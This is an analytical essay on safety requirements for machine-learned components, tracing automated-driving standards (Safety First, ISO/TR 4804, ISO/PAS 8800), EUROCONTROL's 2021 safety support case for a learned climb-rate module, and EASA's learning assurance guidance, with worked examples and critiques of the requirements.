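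FS_7 is useful for learned components because it covers poor performance from any cause, including broken parts, bad weather, technological limits and misuse. A model that performs badly in fog can trigger the same degraded mode as a failed camera, if something detects the poor performance. FD_2 covers the danger that a backup fails during months without use. A monitor therefore has to keep checking the backup while everything else works normally.

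A car in a degraded mode still has to perceive objects, although the paper lists perception in the fail-safe column, which might suggest otherwise. The paper's design for a motorway system therefore includes a second set of sensors, a second unit to combine their data and a second planner, all assigned to FD_6. An engineer who took the requirement for a perception component from the FS_2 line alone would miss what the component has to do in degraded mode.

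### From an industry paper to ISO documents

The companies hoped that a later version would become an international standard, and ISO reused much of the text within about a year. The technical report ISO/TR 4804, *Road vehicles — Safety and cybersecurity for automated driving systems* (2020), covers capabilities, minimal risk conditions, elements and architecture in the same order as the paper. Its annex on deep neural networks, the learned models most common in automated driving, has almost the same title as the paper's appendix.

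The definitions became stricter over time. In the 2019 principles, "fail-operational" means that losing a function must not lead to a safety-related situation, so a car that pulled over safely might qualify. ISO's definition requires the automated driving system to keep its full intended functionality. According to the notes to that definition, safety can still require a limit on how long the fault lasts, or maintenance within a limited time. ISO's definition agrees fairly well with that of Stolte and colleagues, except that ISO's definitions apply only to the automated driving system as a whole, so they could not describe motor A.

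Learned components were a small part of both documents. Wood and colleagues observed that no industry's safety standards had explicitly considered matters such as how to collect a dataset or handle a model's uncertainty. Their appendix proposed four stages of development (define, specify, develop and evaluate, deploy and monitor) and listed the documents that each stage should produce. ISO named validating systems based on machine learning as one of five main challenges, but its annex is informative, so it sets no requirements.

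In 2025 ISO replaced the report with a technical specification, ISO/TS 5083. Learned components now also have their own document, ISO/PAS 8800, which is meant to complement the existing safety standards. Abbaspour and colleagues write that its guidelines apply whenever a safety-critical component contains an AI model, particularly if the risk can be linked to the model's behaviour. They want engineers to examine AI components graded QM as well, because otherwise the old grading, which assumes a driver ready to take over, would determine which models are examined.

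### One lost sensor, from fault to requirement

The Highway Pilot, one of four example systems in *Safety First for Automated Driving*, shows how a fault leads to a requirement on a learned component. It is a Level 3 system that drives at up to 130 km/h on roads with separated carriageways, by day and night, in moderate rain and snow. One possible fault is dirt covering its front lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

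The sensor set has to detect that the lidar is blinded, either through the lidar's own checks or by comparing its data with data from the camera and radar. A monitor reports the problem to the mode manager, which chooses between normal and degraded driving. The mode manager then selects a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the car to a minimal risk condition. For reduced sensor vision, Wood and colleagues prescribe slowing to 80 km/h and staying in the lane. If someone cleans the lidar and all capabilities return, the car may resume normal operation. When the car reaches the end of its operational design domain, it asks the driver to take over or stops in its lane.

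Many engineers use "minimal risk condition" only for a standstill, but Wood and colleagues also include limited operation and a takeover by the driver. ISO's definition refers to reducing crash risk when the car cannot complete its trip, which fits poorly if the car is still travelling at 80 km/h.

The lower speed determines how far the car must be able to see. Suppose it reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. From 130 km/h it needs about 148 metres to stop, and from 80 km/h about 61 metres. With a small margin, this gives a requirement for the learned perception component:

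- When the front lidar's data are missing or invalid, report any stationary car in the vehicle's own lane from at least 65 metres away, on motorways, by day and night, in moderate rain and snow.

The requirement covers the degraded mode but not the seconds the car takes to slow down for it. When the lidar fails, the car is still travelling at 130 km/h. Firm braking slows it to 80 km/h within about 100 metres, inside the stretch the lidar had already shown to be free of stationary cars. Gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared takes about 220 metres, so for part of that distance the car would be driving too fast for what it can see. The engineers can require firm braking, which is unpleasant, and risky if a lorry is close behind, or require the remaining sensors to see further.

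The requirement also affects the training data. Most recordings come from cars whose sensors all work, so a model may learn to rely on the lidar and do badly without it. Wood and colleagues want the datasets to cover the whole range of inputs, including difficult cases, and a missing lidar belongs in that range. Developers can easily simulate one by deleting the lidar data from existing recordings, but a dirty lidar may still deliver data, with a few wrong distances. For that case, developers would need some recordings with real dirt, and Wood and colleagues say that real data should outweigh artificial data.

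A separate model for the degraded mode may fail in the same situations as the main model if both were trained on the same recordings. To meet FD_2, the monitor must also check during normal driving that perception would work without the lidar.

This kind of derivation needs a perception component that the requirement can apply to. Wood and colleagues recommend dividing the system into modules and exclude designs in which one network turns raw sensor data directly into driving commands. Such a network may not output a list of detected cars, so the requirement "report any stationary car" would not apply to any of its outputs. Engineers could still require the whole car to stop in time, but that is harder to test than a requirement on perception.

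The final stop is the least convincing part of the chain. If the Highway Pilot has to stop with reduced means, it follows the last valid course it planned. Wood and colleagues concede that the car might leave its lane, but they call this very unlikely and describe the mode as "free of unreasonable risk", without giving figures. A car stopped in a motorway lane also endangers the traffic behind it. Stolte and colleagues are more careful. They only presume that the minimal risk condition in their driving example is safe, and they note that proving it requires further research.

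### When the fallback depends on staff

The Urban Pilot, a Level 4 example for city fleets, has no driver who can take over. After a failure it slows to 15 km/h, stops in the next safe place and informs a remote operator, who decides what to do next, such as sending a tow truck. Wood and colleagues see no need to monitor the remote operator's attention, because the operator is a trained expert. But they don't specify how many operators there must be, so a stopped car may have to wait for one to become free, however expert they are.

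Suppose a fleet of 800 cars makes 200 calls an hour to its operators in normal traffic, and each call takes three minutes. That keeps ten operators busy on average, so a staff of 15 would normally be enough. Then a power cut switches off the city's traffic lights, and all 800 cars stop and call within a few minutes. The 15 operators need 160 minutes to handle all the calls. Many streets would be blocked for over two hours, even if every car carried out its minimal risk manoeuvre correctly.

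A technical backup can fail at the same time as the system it backs up. Wood and colleagues suggest that cars could receive the state of traffic lights by radio from the roadside, as a backup to the camera. If the transmitter shares a power supply with the lights, a power cut leaves the car without either source.

ISO's definition of availability covers the automated driving system and expressly leaves out human factors, so the system could count as fully available while the staff shortage kept its cars standing still. A safety support requirement suits this case better because it can cover staff as well as equipment. One for the fleet might be that if every car calls within a ten-minute period, any car blocking a lane gets an answer within five minutes. The company could meet it by having more staff on call or by giving priority to cars that block traffic. It could also reduce the number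 of calls by requiring the cars to cross junctions with unlit traffic lights without help, which would place a new requirement on the learned perception component.

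## EUROCONTROL's safety support case for a learned climb and descent module, 2021

EUROCONTROL published Krastev's draft safety support case in February 2021 to help EASA prepare guidance on machine learning. The climb and descent module was still an experiment in EUROCONTROL's laboratory at the time. The document traces one small software change from its possible failures to 18 safety support requirements, showing how the method works on a real learned component. It contains very little evidence that anyone had met the requirements.

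### The change and its scope

EUROCONTROL manages the flow of air traffic across Europe. It collects airlines' flight plans and predicts how many aircraft will enter each sector, a block of airspace that one team of controllers handles. When too many aircraft are heading for the same sector, it arranges delays or other routes. To do this, it calculates each flight's four-dimensional trajectory, which is the aircraft's position and height at each moment from take-off to landing.

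The climb and descent are the hardest parts of a flight to predict. The existing software, Curtain, uses a fixed performance table called the Base of Aircraft Data (BADA). Gheorghe (2024) explains how the flow management system uses this table in *Prediction of Aircraft Take-off Weight using Machine Learning*, a thesis written at EUROCONTROL. For each aircraft type and height range, the table gives climb rates for a low, a nominal and a high weight. If the airline has filed the take-off weight, the system interpolates between these rates. Otherwise it assumes the nominal weight. Airlines usually don't disclose the real weight because it reveals how they operate. A full aircraft leaving for the Canary Islands and a half-empty one of the same type on a one-hour flight will therefore often get the same predicted climb rate, although the lighter one climbs faster.

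After the change, Curtain would send the learned module a request whenever it needed to build or update a trajectory, and use the answer for the climb and descent parts. The change is small, adding one module and modifying one program on the same servers. But several systems share Curtain, and through them its trajectories reach the services for flight planning, flow management and assigning transponder codes, the numbers that identify aircraft on radar.

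Krastev's assumption that people and procedures would be unaffected is doubtful. It relies on operators continuing to check whether trajectories look realistic, as they can now. EASA, which uses the same module as an example in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, estimates that the systems calculate 300 million trajectories a day, so people can look at only a tiny fraction of them. Operators have also had years to learn where the table goes wrong, whereas a learned module's errors may vary between airlines or airports in ways that nobody knows at first.

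### From a failure to a requirement

The analysis starts with a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a table that lists how each part can fail and the effects of each failure. It covers only the parts that the change adds or affects, and only failures that the analysts considered credible. For each failure, they worked out what the service's users would receive, such as partial data, wrong data or nothing. They then matched the failure to a degraded mode that EUROCONTROL had already specified for that service.

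| Service | Degraded mode that harms integrity | Degraded mode that harms availability |
|---|---|---|
| Flight planning | Incorrect or partial flight plan data | Total interruption of the flight plan processing system |
| Flow management | Incorrect demand data, faulty balancing of demand and capacity, or corrupted helpdesk support | Total interruption of the flow management system |
| Transponder codes | Incorrect code assignment | Total interruption of code assignment |

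None of the failures needed a new degraded mode, which is useful because users have already planned for the existing modes and the service specifications can stay as they are. But the existing labels are so broad that almost any bad trajectory counts as "incorrect flight plan data", so a match is little evidence of how often the new failures would happen or which flights they would affect.

The causal analysis came next and consisted of guided brainstorming sessions. Six people took part in the assessment between November 2020 and January 2021, including a system architect, a senior developer, the laboratory's manager and Krastev, a safety expert. For each failure, they looked for causes in the new or changed software. They then wrote requirements to prevent the cause, make it less likely or stop the failure from reaching the service. They also noted how users could protect themselves, but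 did not count these measures in their own assessment because they belong in the users' safety assessments.

Krastev's summary lists the failures by case number, with the details in an attached spreadsheet, but two invented failures show how the derivation works.

If the server runs short of memory on a busy morning, the module slows down. Curtain waits for climb rates, unfinished trajectories accumulate, and soon the system cannot process flight plans. This affects many flights, so it counts against availability and matches "total interruption of the flight plan processing system". Possible causes are more requests than were tested, or another program using up the memory. The resulting requirements are load tests before operation, memory monitoring during operation, and an alarm when a prediction takes too long.

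Suppose the module predicts a climb of 4,000 feet per minute for a heavily loaded aircraft that can climb at only 1,800. One trajectory is wrong, so this is an integrity failure and matches "incorrect or partial flight plan data". A possible cause is that the training data contained few flights like this one. The requirements are to test how well the model generalises, include a plausibility check in Curtain, and define when Curtain should use the table instead.

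One of the real cases, CnD-02, has two variants. The first counts against integrity for all three services and the second against availability, presumably because the same failure can affect few flights or many. Another, CnD-08, counts against both integrity and availability but isn't split into variants. Five cases count only against flight plan data, even though flow management uses the same trajectories. This is probably because a single misplaced flight barely changes the number of aircraft expected in a sector.

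### The 18 requirements

Krastev lists the requirements by number, with the five for normal operation last. They are grouped here by the failure they control, with the wording slightly shortened.

| Failure | Requirement | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| The model learns badly or its software has faults | R-06: apply learning assurance to the module to optimise generalisation | Learned module |
| | R-07: carry out adequate tests of the module | Learned module |
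| | R-08: carry out focused tests of TensorFlow, the software library that runs the model | Learned module |
| | R-13: comply with software assurance level 4 | Flight plan and flow management systems |
| A wrong rate appears in operation | R-02: return an error code if the module can detect an incorrect prediction | Learned module |
| | R-03: have means to detect an incorrect prediction | Curtain |
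| | R-04: check the prediction against established criteria | Curtain |
| | R-05: implement rules for using the alternative calculation | Curtain |
| | R-10: design and run a test to refine the validity threshold | Curtain's check |
| A rate arrives late or not at all | R-09: measure the time to obtain a prediction and trigger an alarm at a defined threshold | Software around the module |
| | R-11: carry out load tests | Module and software around it |
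| | R-12: monitor memory, disk space and processor load in operation | Shared servers |
| Any of these | R-01: have another way to calculate the rate, such as the BADA table | Curtain |
| None (normal operation) | R-14: train the model with industry-recognised technology and consider TensorFlow | Learned module |
| | R-15: generalise correctly, and verify this with real flight plans before operation | Learned module |
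| | R-16: provide an interface for Curtain | Learned module |
| | R-17: process up to 100 requests per second; Curtain sends a request for each new or updated trajectory | Learned module and Curtain |
| | R-18: process the module's predictions | Curtain |

Only four of the 13 requirements that control failures apply to the learned module alone. Three of those cover how people develop and test it, and the fourth, R-02, governs what it does in operation. "Learning assurance" in R-06 is EASA's term for planned work that shows a model was trained properly. Most of the protection comes from ordinary software, which is sensible because an engineer can specify exactly when Curtain should reject a rate and test that it does.

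The requirements are much less exact than this approach would allow. R-07 requires "adequate" tests without defining the word, and R-04 relies on criteria that do not appear in the document. R-09 and R-10 refer to thresholds without giving their values. The only performance figure is the 100 requests per second. R-03 and R-04 also overlap, since checking predictions against criteria is one way to detect incorrect predictions. Yet Krastev links R-03 only to flight plan data and R-04 to all three services.

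The fallback in R-01 is the only measure that Krastev links to all six degraded modes, including the total interruptions. But one assumption in the same document is that the module, Curtain and other critical programs share memory, disk and processors, so a shortage would affect them all. If the server runs out of memory, Curtain may be unable to use the table either. The protection against this comes from R-11 and R-12, which are meant to prevent a shortage.

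The module's design weakens the fallback further. According to EASA, the module is a library that Curtain calls inside its own program, because a network call would be too slow. A serious crash in such a library usually brings down the program that called it. That program calculates all flight profiles, and EASA notes that its failure causes the whole flow management system to fail. After such a crash, Curtain could not look up a rate in the table. A timer that Curtain reads after getting an answer would also miss a hang in the library, so the alarm for R-09 needs to run separately.

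Krastev identifies ten of the 18 requirements as permanent and recommends adding them to EUROCONTROL's baseline safety support case, which covers the services as a whole. The ten don't include R-09, R-11 and R-12, the three that deal specifically with late or missing predictions. The baseline may already have had similar requirements, at least for monitoring the servers. Otherwise the omission is a mistake, since servers can run short of memory years after the module enters service.

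### One trajectory or many

Krastev classes failures that affect one or a few trajectories as integrity failures, and those that affect more as availability failures. The monitoring criteria help to explain this. A few errors produce some wrong data, but when the error rate in trajectory calculation exceeds a defined threshold, the criteria count the service as interrupted.

This works when the software detects the errors, but much less well if the module is slightly wrong for every flight of one aircraft type.

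Suppose 1,500 of the 30,000 flights on a normal day use the same aircraft type, and the module overestimates the climb rate of all of them by 10%. If one of these aircraft climbs at 2,000 feet per minute, the system predicts 2,200. Nine minutes after passing 10,000 feet, the aircraft is at 28,000 feet, but its predicted height is 29,800. If it crosses a sector boundary then, and the airspace beyond divides at 28,500 feet, the system counts it in the upper sector when it enters the lower one. With six such flights in an hour, the system might predict 34 aircraft in a lower sector that can handle 38, when 40 will enter it.

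This is an integrity problem by Krastev's definition, because every trajectory arrives on time but is wrong. Classifying it by the number of trajectories would make it an availability failure, with total interruption as the matching degraded mode, even though nothing has been interrupted.

The classification matters because it determines the requirements. The availability requirements cover timing, load, memory and the fallback, and none of them would detect a climb rate that is 10% too high. The integrity requirements do include a check on the prediction, but it would probably miss this error too, because it has to allow for real differences in climb rate between light and heavy aircraft.

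The monitoring criteria would also fail to detect the error, because there would be no interruptions to count. It would appear in the integrity figure only if somebody reported the extra traffic and an investigator then traced it to the module instead of attributing it to the weather or late departures.

Krastev assumes that consecutive wrong predictions cannot occur, but Gheorghe's results suggest that errors confined to one type are a real possibility. Her model was different in that it used decision trees to predict take-off weights, and she trained it on about 98,000 flights to and from Amsterdam. But she then used the weights to look up climb rates in the same BADA tables, and compared these with the actual climb rates of nearly 25,000 other flights.

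On average, the learned weights made almost no difference. The error in climb rate was 22.02% with them and 22.00% with the nominal weights. For the Boeing 737-800 the error fell from 32% to 28%, while for the Embraer 190 it rose from 24% to 35%. The learned model accounted for about two thirds of that rise, since the error was already close to 28% with the weights airlines had filed.

The predicted weights for the Embraer 190 were off by 4% on average in Amsterdam, but by 32% at Paris Charles de Gaulle and 36% at Charleroi in Belgium. The averages for all aircraft at the two new airports were only about 4% and 3%, so an overall average can be good even when the result for one type is bad. Krastev's module learned from far more data, and these results do not show that it had the same weakness.

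It would be better to ask first whether the output is missing or wrong, and then how many flights are affected. The error in the example would then be an integrity failure with a wide reach, and would call for a requirement of its own:

- For each aircraft type, compare predicted and actual climb rates every day, and use the BADA table for that type if the average error exceeds 5%.

EUROCONTROL already receives about five million position reports a day, so it has the data for this. If individual flights differ from their predictions by about 20%, the average over 1,500 flights is uncertain by about half a percentage point, and a 10% error would be obvious within a day. An aircraft type with four flights a day would need nearly a month to reach an uncertainty of two percentage points, so Curtain might do better to use the table from the start for rare types.

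### Behaviour when nothing fails

Krastev doesn't specify how much more accurate the learned module should make trajectories in normal operation, arguing that nobody could credibly estimate this before trying the module in operation. Actual trajectories depend on controllers' instructions, airlines' operating procedures, the real take-off weight and differences between the forecast and the actual weather, none of which the system can predict well.

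The case therefore has a qualitative requirement, that the learned rates should "in general" make trajectories more accurate than the table does. Krastev explains that the table may do equally well for some flights, for example when controllers place no restrictions on the climb. This is fair, but the wording would also allow the module to be much worse for one aircraft type as long as most flights improved. A numerical requirement was probably feasible, because EUROCONTROL could have replayed past traffic with both methods and compared the results, as it later did.

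The capacity requirement, by contrast, looks too low. R-17 requires the module to process up to 100 requests per second, but if the systems calculate 300 million trajectories a day, they calculate about 3,500 a second on average and more at busy times. The figures may be compatible, because several copies of the profile program run in parallel and the limit might apply to each copy. Even then, meeting the average demand would take 35 copies working at full capacity, assuming that each trajectory needs only one prediction. Neither Krastev nor EASA explains the difference. If R-17 applies to the whole system, the module could pass its load test and still be unable to meet demand in operation.

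The remaining assumption is that Curtain's own calculation cannot fail for all flights, because it has worked in operation for years. That record is good evidence for the calculation, but weaker evidence for the new code that decides when to use it. The tables will stay reliable only if somebody keeps adding new aircraft types after the module has taken over most of the work.

### What evidence was missing

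Krastev describes four steps: understanding the change, analysing its failures, examining normal behaviour, and providing evidence that the system meets the requirements. The 2021 document covers the first three. For the fourth, it has a table of the 18 requirements with columns for the justification and its source, but both columns are marked only "to be completed". Krastev planned to fill them in for a future software release if EUROCONTROL decided to go ahead.

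The conclusion nevertheless describes the assessment as valid and complete. This is reasonable if it means that the analysis covers every part of the change. But an argument that the service will behave only as specified also needs evidence, so the document is a plan for a safety support case rather than a finished one.

The monitoring criteria were also unfinished. They had no target values, so EUROCONTROL could have counted interruptions and incorrect outputs without knowing how many were too many. Krastev proposes recovery time as a second measure of integrity. It runs from when the technical helpdesk receives a report until the correct output returns, so it excludes any time the module was wrong before the report. If the module is wrong for six weeks before anyone reports it, and a technician then switches to the table within an hour, the recorded recovery time is at most one hour.

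### The module's data and model

EASA's concept paper reproduces the requirements and adds much of the information about the module that the safety support case leaves out. However, it is not an independent check, because François Triboulet, who coordinated between the two organisations, signed the safety support case and reviewed the concept paper.

The developers used almost every flight in EUROCONTROL's area from January 2018 to September 2020, together with weather forecasts from the UK Met Office. They had to turn each flight into examples of climb and descent rates for particular height ranges. Suppose radar reports show an aircraft at 17,800 feet at 10:00:00 and 1,000 feet higher every 30 seconds after that. Linear interpolation puts it at 18,000 feet at 10:00:06 and at 20,000 feet at 10:01:06, so the example for the range from 18,000 to 20,000 feet is a climb rate of 2,000 feet per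 minute.

The calculated rates were noisy, so the developers smoothed them with a moving average over five values. They also removed level flight and "yo-yo" flights, which climb and descend several times. Removing yo-yo flights makes training easier, but the module would still have to make predictions for them, because nobody knows before departure which flights controllers will move up and down.

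According to EASA, the developers also removed examples with climb rates above 1,000 feet per minute as physically unrealistic, about 0.1% of 400 million. The limit must be a misprint or apply to something else, because airliners routinely climb at twice that rate and such a limit would have removed a large share of the data.

The developers started with about 40 inputs and ranked them by permutation importance, which measures how much worse a model performs when the values of one input are shuffled between examples. For climbs, the height range ranked first, the climb rate from the existing flight profile second, and wind near the bottom.

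The final ten inputs are the height range, the existing climb rate, the aircraft's type and registration, the airline, the day of the year, and the latitude and longitude of the departure and destination airports. Take-off weight and wind are not included. The destination and airline presumably indicate weight indirectly, because long flights need more fuel.

The fallback is less independent of the module than it seems, because the module takes the existing climb rate as an input and that rate comes from BADA. If the BADA table has a wrong rate for one aircraft type, the module may repeat the error, and Curtain can only fall back on the same wrong rate. A check that compares the two might miss the error because they agree. The table doesn't depend on the module, so it remains a good fallback when the fault is in the learned model.

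The model is a neural network with ten inputs, six hidden layers of 512, 512, 256, 256, 128 and 64 units, and one output. It has about half a million adjustable numbers, which is small enough to give answers quickly. The developers trained it by adjusting these numbers to reduce its error, but accounts differ on how they measured that error. EASA gives the mean absolute error, while Gheorghe, who used EUROCONTROL's internal report on the project, gives the root mean square error. The choice affects what the model learns. Ten errors of 100 feet per minute have the same total absolute error as one of 1,000, but when errors are squared, the single large error counts ten times as much as the ten small ones combined. A developer mainly worried about large errors would prefer the root mean square error.

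The use case defines the module's operational design domain as little more than a geographical area, the European Civil Aviation Conference area. The developers argued that the data cover this area fully because EUROCONTROL archives every flight it processes. They justified completeness by citing the length of the period and the thousands of people who use the archive every day. These are good reasons to trust the records of past flights, but they do not show that the data represent flights by an aircraft type that enters service in 2022, or by an airline that opens a base at an airport it has never used.

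EASA acknowledges this gap. Nobody had yet investigated the module's robustness, including how it would respond to an unknown airport or aircraft type. The question is more urgent because developers can configure the library to replace invalid inputs with acceptable ones. If they applied this to aircraft types, the module might treat a new type as a familiar one and return a normal-looking rate, with no error code to show that Curtain should use the table instead.

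The developers also examined threats to the module's security, such as someone corrupting the training data, and considered the isolation of their systems sufficient protection. They rated the need for availability as low. This is consistent with the safety analysis because the rating covers only the systems for developing the model, which could stop for a week without affecting any flight.

### How accurate the module was

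The developers set aside a random 5% of about 370 million examples as a test set, and used 20% of the rest to guide training. EASA puts the test set at 25 million examples, although 5% of 370 million is 18.5 million. Either size is large enough for precise statistics, but the examples are not independent of the training data.

At 30,000 flights a day, the data would contain about 12 examples per flight, one for each height range. With a random split, the chance that a test example has no other example from the same flight in the training data is less than one in a million. The model has therefore nearly always been trained on another part of the same climb, with the same aircraft, weight and weather. The effect of this overlap may be small, because a model with half a million parameters cannot memorise hundreds of millions of examples, but it cannot be measured with this test set.

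The 2021 edition of EASA's concept paper describes a better method in another of the agency's use cases, a learned tool for spacing aircraft on final approach. The tool's developers kept all flights that landed on the same day together, in either the training data or the test data, so that related flights could not end up in both.

The most useful test of the climb and descent module replayed whole days of traffic through the flow management system, once with the existing method and once with the learned rates. Gheorghe explains that the results measure how far predicted trajectories differed in height from the ones aircraft flew. EASA reports results for three days.

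| Day | Within the period of the training data? | Reduction in average deviation | Reduction in maximum deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2020 | Yes | 5.5% | 10.7% |
| 10 August 2020 | Yes | 6.1% | 11.0% |
| 18 December 2020 | No | 4.6% | 8.5% |

EASA calls these improvements significant. They are at least consistent across the test days, which include a cold day with heavy traffic and a hot day during the pandemic. But the first two days fall within the period covered by the training data, so the model had probably learned from many of the same flights. Only the December day tests the model on new traffic, and it shows the smallest improvement. The other results may therefore be slightly inflated, although a single day could also differ by chance.

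An improvement of about 5% is modest. A prediction that was 2,000 feet off would now be about 1,900 feet off. A larger improvement may not have been possible, because part of the deviation comes from controllers' instructions, which no model can predict from a flight plan. The results meet Krastev's requirement that accuracy should improve "in general", but EASA doesn't break them down by aircraft type or airport, so the module may have been less accurate than the table for some of them.

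### Whether it entered service

The project did not reach operation. Gheorghe reports that EUROCONTROL suspended it because other projects had higher priority, and that its report remained an internal draft. She also writes that the flight plan and flow management systems in use at the time did not use machine learning. The developers had most likely built the module into a version of the flow management system that they used for tests such as the replays, which would explain why EASA describes the library as delivered to that system and used in its "operational context".

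Later documents give no sign that EUROCONTROL resumed work on the module. In *AI for the Aviation Network*, Cramet (2024) listed flight prediction among EUROCONTROL's uses of AI but did not mention the module, although he had taken part in its safety support assessment as manager of the laboratory. EUROCONTROL has since been introducing a new network management system. The *iNM Wave 2.3 Release Notes* (2026) list one product for flow management and one for airport towers as the main contents of the April 2026 release. If EUROCONTROL returns to the module, it will have to retrain it, because the newest flights in the module's data are from September 2020. It will then need new accuracy results as well as the evidence that was missing in 2021.

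## What the European aviation regulator asks of learned components, 2020 to 2026

Krastev's safety support case required "learning assurance" for the climb and descent module but gave few details. EASA was working out what learning assurance should involve at the same time. It wants developers to provide evidence about the data and training as well as tests of the finished software, and to protect the service against remaining errors. Nearly all of this is still guidance or a proposal. For a weather or flow management provider, the binding rule in October 2026 is still ATM/ANS.OR.C.005, which treats a learned component like any other change to the system.

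### Two studies with an avionics company

EASA developed much of its method in two joint projects with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds autonomous flight control software. The first ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and used a camera-based landing guidance system as its example. The second, from July 2020 to May 2021, used a system that finds other aircraft in camera images. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) reports on the second project and summarises the first.

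Daedalean had a commercial interest in the result because it was preparing to sell avionics based on machine learning. The report carries a disclaimer that it creates no expectations about future certification.

The first project's main product was a W-shaped development process, which became the foundation for EASA's later guidance. Cima and colleagues write that engineers have since tried it successfully in other aviation applications. That probably means the engineers could carry out the steps, which doesn't show that the resulting systems fail less often.

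### Why tests of the finished software are not enough

In conventional aviation software, engineers can trace each piece of code to a requirement and test whether the code meets it. In a learned component, data and code together determine what the component does. Cima and colleagues describe supervised learning, the usual kind of training, as approximating a function *f* that is too complicated to program. The developers collect inputs *x* with the matching values *f(x)*, usually with some measurement error, and fit a model to these pairs that should give nearly the same answers as *f*.

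For the climb and descent module, *x* describes a flight and *f(x)* is the aircraft's rate of climb. Developers can check the model only on flights with a recorded rate of climb. The module has ten inputs, and if each could take just 20 values, there would be about 10 trillion combinations. At 100 predictions a second, running the model on all of them would take more than 3,000 years, and the correct rate of climb would be unknown for almost all of them.

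Tests therefore use a sample, and their value depends on what the sample contains. Suppose a model gets 98% of 10,000 test flights right, and 100 of those flights are by turboprops. The 200 errors could include every turboprop flight. Anyone who saw only the finished software and the 98% figure would miss this, but a record of what was in the data would show that the test provided little evidence about turboprops.

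In its 2021 draft guidance, quoted in Aviation Today (2021), EASA wanted to shift assurance towards the correctness and representativeness of the data, and the learning and its verification. It saw the main challenge as guaranteeing that a model trained on samples "can generalize with an adequate performance on unseen operational data".

This also changes how engineers write requirements. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) acknowledges that breaking system requirements down into requirements for ever smaller parts may not fully describe a learned component's behaviour. The breakdown has to stop at the model, so requirements on the data and the learning process in effect replace the missing lower layers of requirements.

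### The W-shaped process, step by step

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. Requirements become more detailed down the left side, and tests proceed up the right side from the smallest parts to the whole system. The W joins two Vs. The first ends with a verified trained model, and the second ends with verified software on the hardware that will run it in operation.

The table follows the steps that Cima and colleagues describe, with the invented weather company as the example.

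| Step | What the developers do | The weather company's wind model |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements management | Set requirements for the system and allocate some to the learned component | Wind speeds within ten knots over the Alps, with at most 4% of forecasts outside that limit |
| Data management | Collect, label and process datasets for training, validation and testing | Match station reports with winds that aircraft measured |
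| Learning process management | Choose the metrics, candidate designs, selection strategy and computing environment | Decide to count errors above ten knots |
| Model training | Train candidates and compare them on the validation data, repeatedly | Train 20 networks and keep the best |
| Learning process verification | Evaluate the chosen model on the test data and study where it fails | Discover that errors grow when mountain stations are missing |
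| Model implementation | Convert the model to run on the operational hardware and software | Compress the model for the company's server |
| Inference model verification and integration | Check the converted model's accuracy, running time and memory use | Repeat the accuracy test on the server |
| Independent data and learning verification | Check that the data met their requirements and that the team used them correctly | A second engineer confirms that no test day appears in the training data |
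| Requirements verification | Check the component and the system against the original requirements | Test the whole service, including the 30-second fallback |

The order matters most for the test data. The 2020 report described this part misleadingly, and Cima and colleagues correct it by explaining that the team chooses between models using the validation data, not the test data. Suppose the weather company ignored this and ran all 20 networks on the same 1,000 test forecasts. If every network's true rate of missing the ten-knot limit is 5%, each should miss it about 50 times. But if their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one network misses it 40 times or fewer is roughly 80%. The company would pick that network and conclude that it meets the 4% requirement, although its true miss rate is 5%. The team can test several models on the same data, but has to control this carefully.

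Implementing a trained model can also invalidate earlier evidence. Developers usually train a model on different equipment from what will run it, and they may simplify it to make it faster. Suppose the wind model misses the limit in 3.9% of forecasts before conversion. Rounding its internal numbers changes most forecasts by less than a knot, but moves another 0.3% of them from just inside the limit to just outside. The converted model misses the limit in 4.2% of forecasts and fails the requirement, although the code has no errors. For this reason, Cima and colleagues consider it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold in the operational environment. Krastev's requirement to test the TensorFlow library covers part of this risk, but not the effect of simplifying the model.

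The independent check of the data works only if the data requirements are specific. A second engineer can easily confirm that a dataset contains at least 200 hours of easterly winds above 30 knots, but not that it is "representative of Alpine weather".

### Which requirements a learned component needs

EASA turned the results of the studies into guidance in two stages. *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications* appeared in December 2021 and covers systems that assist people. *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* followed in March 2024 and adds systems that work in a team with people. Both follow the W-shaped process. The 2021 paper also has chapters on planning, configuration management and quality assurance. Configuration management records which data and settings produced which model. Without that record, nobody can tell which evidence applies to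 the version in service.

EASA's guidance has four building blocks. The trustworthiness analysis describes the application and assesses its safety, security and ethics. AI assurance covers the data, the learning and the means of explaining the model to engineers. Human factors covers the people who use the system, and safety risk mitigation addresses the remaining risk.

In its 2026 paper, EASA lists questions that authorities can put to anyone who proposes a learned system. Each question points to a kind of requirement. The following invented requirements for the climb and descent module would answer them:

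- For the intended function and its limits: predict climb and descent rates for flow management, and do not supply them to tools that separate aircraft.
- For the operating conditions: accept requests only for aircraft types with at least 1,000 flights in the training data.
- For performance: on days outside the training period, be at least as accurate as the fixed table for every accepted aircraft type.
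- For abnormal and rare cases: return an error code when the departure airport is unknown.
- For the data: include flights from every month of the year for each accepted aircraft type.
- For monitoring after deployment: record every input and prediction, and report each week how the inputs differ from the training data.
- For the people involved: alert an operator when the fixed table has replaced the module for more than 5% of flights in an hour.

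Krastev's 18 requirements cover some of this, including generalisation, error codes and server monitoring, but none covers what the training data must contain. A developer could therefore have met all 18 with a dataset that left out a whole group of aircraft. The omission is understandable because the document dates from February 2021, before EASA had published its guidance.

EASA distinguishes the operating conditions of a system (its operational domain) from those of the learned component inside it (its operational design domain). A blog post, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), summarises the opening chapters of EASA's latest draft and reports that EASA treats these two domains as a "proxy" for traceability. The developer can show that an input lay within declared and tested limits, even though they can't point to a rule that explains the output.

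This gives much weaker assurance than a traced rule does. A flight is within the limits on each input if its airport, airline and aircraft type are all familiar. But if the airline has never flown that type from that airport, the training data may still contain nothing like it. Limits on combinations of inputs would help, but they are harder to write, and nobody can list every combination.

### How uncertainty enters the safety assessment

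The traffic detection system from the second Daedalean project shows how a safety assessment changes when one part is a neural network. The network looks for aircraft in each camera image, and a conventional program, the tracker, links the detections across images. The system can fail by missing an aircraft or by reporting one that isn't there. Missing an aircraft on a collision course is usually worse, although a false report could lead to a needless manoeuvre.

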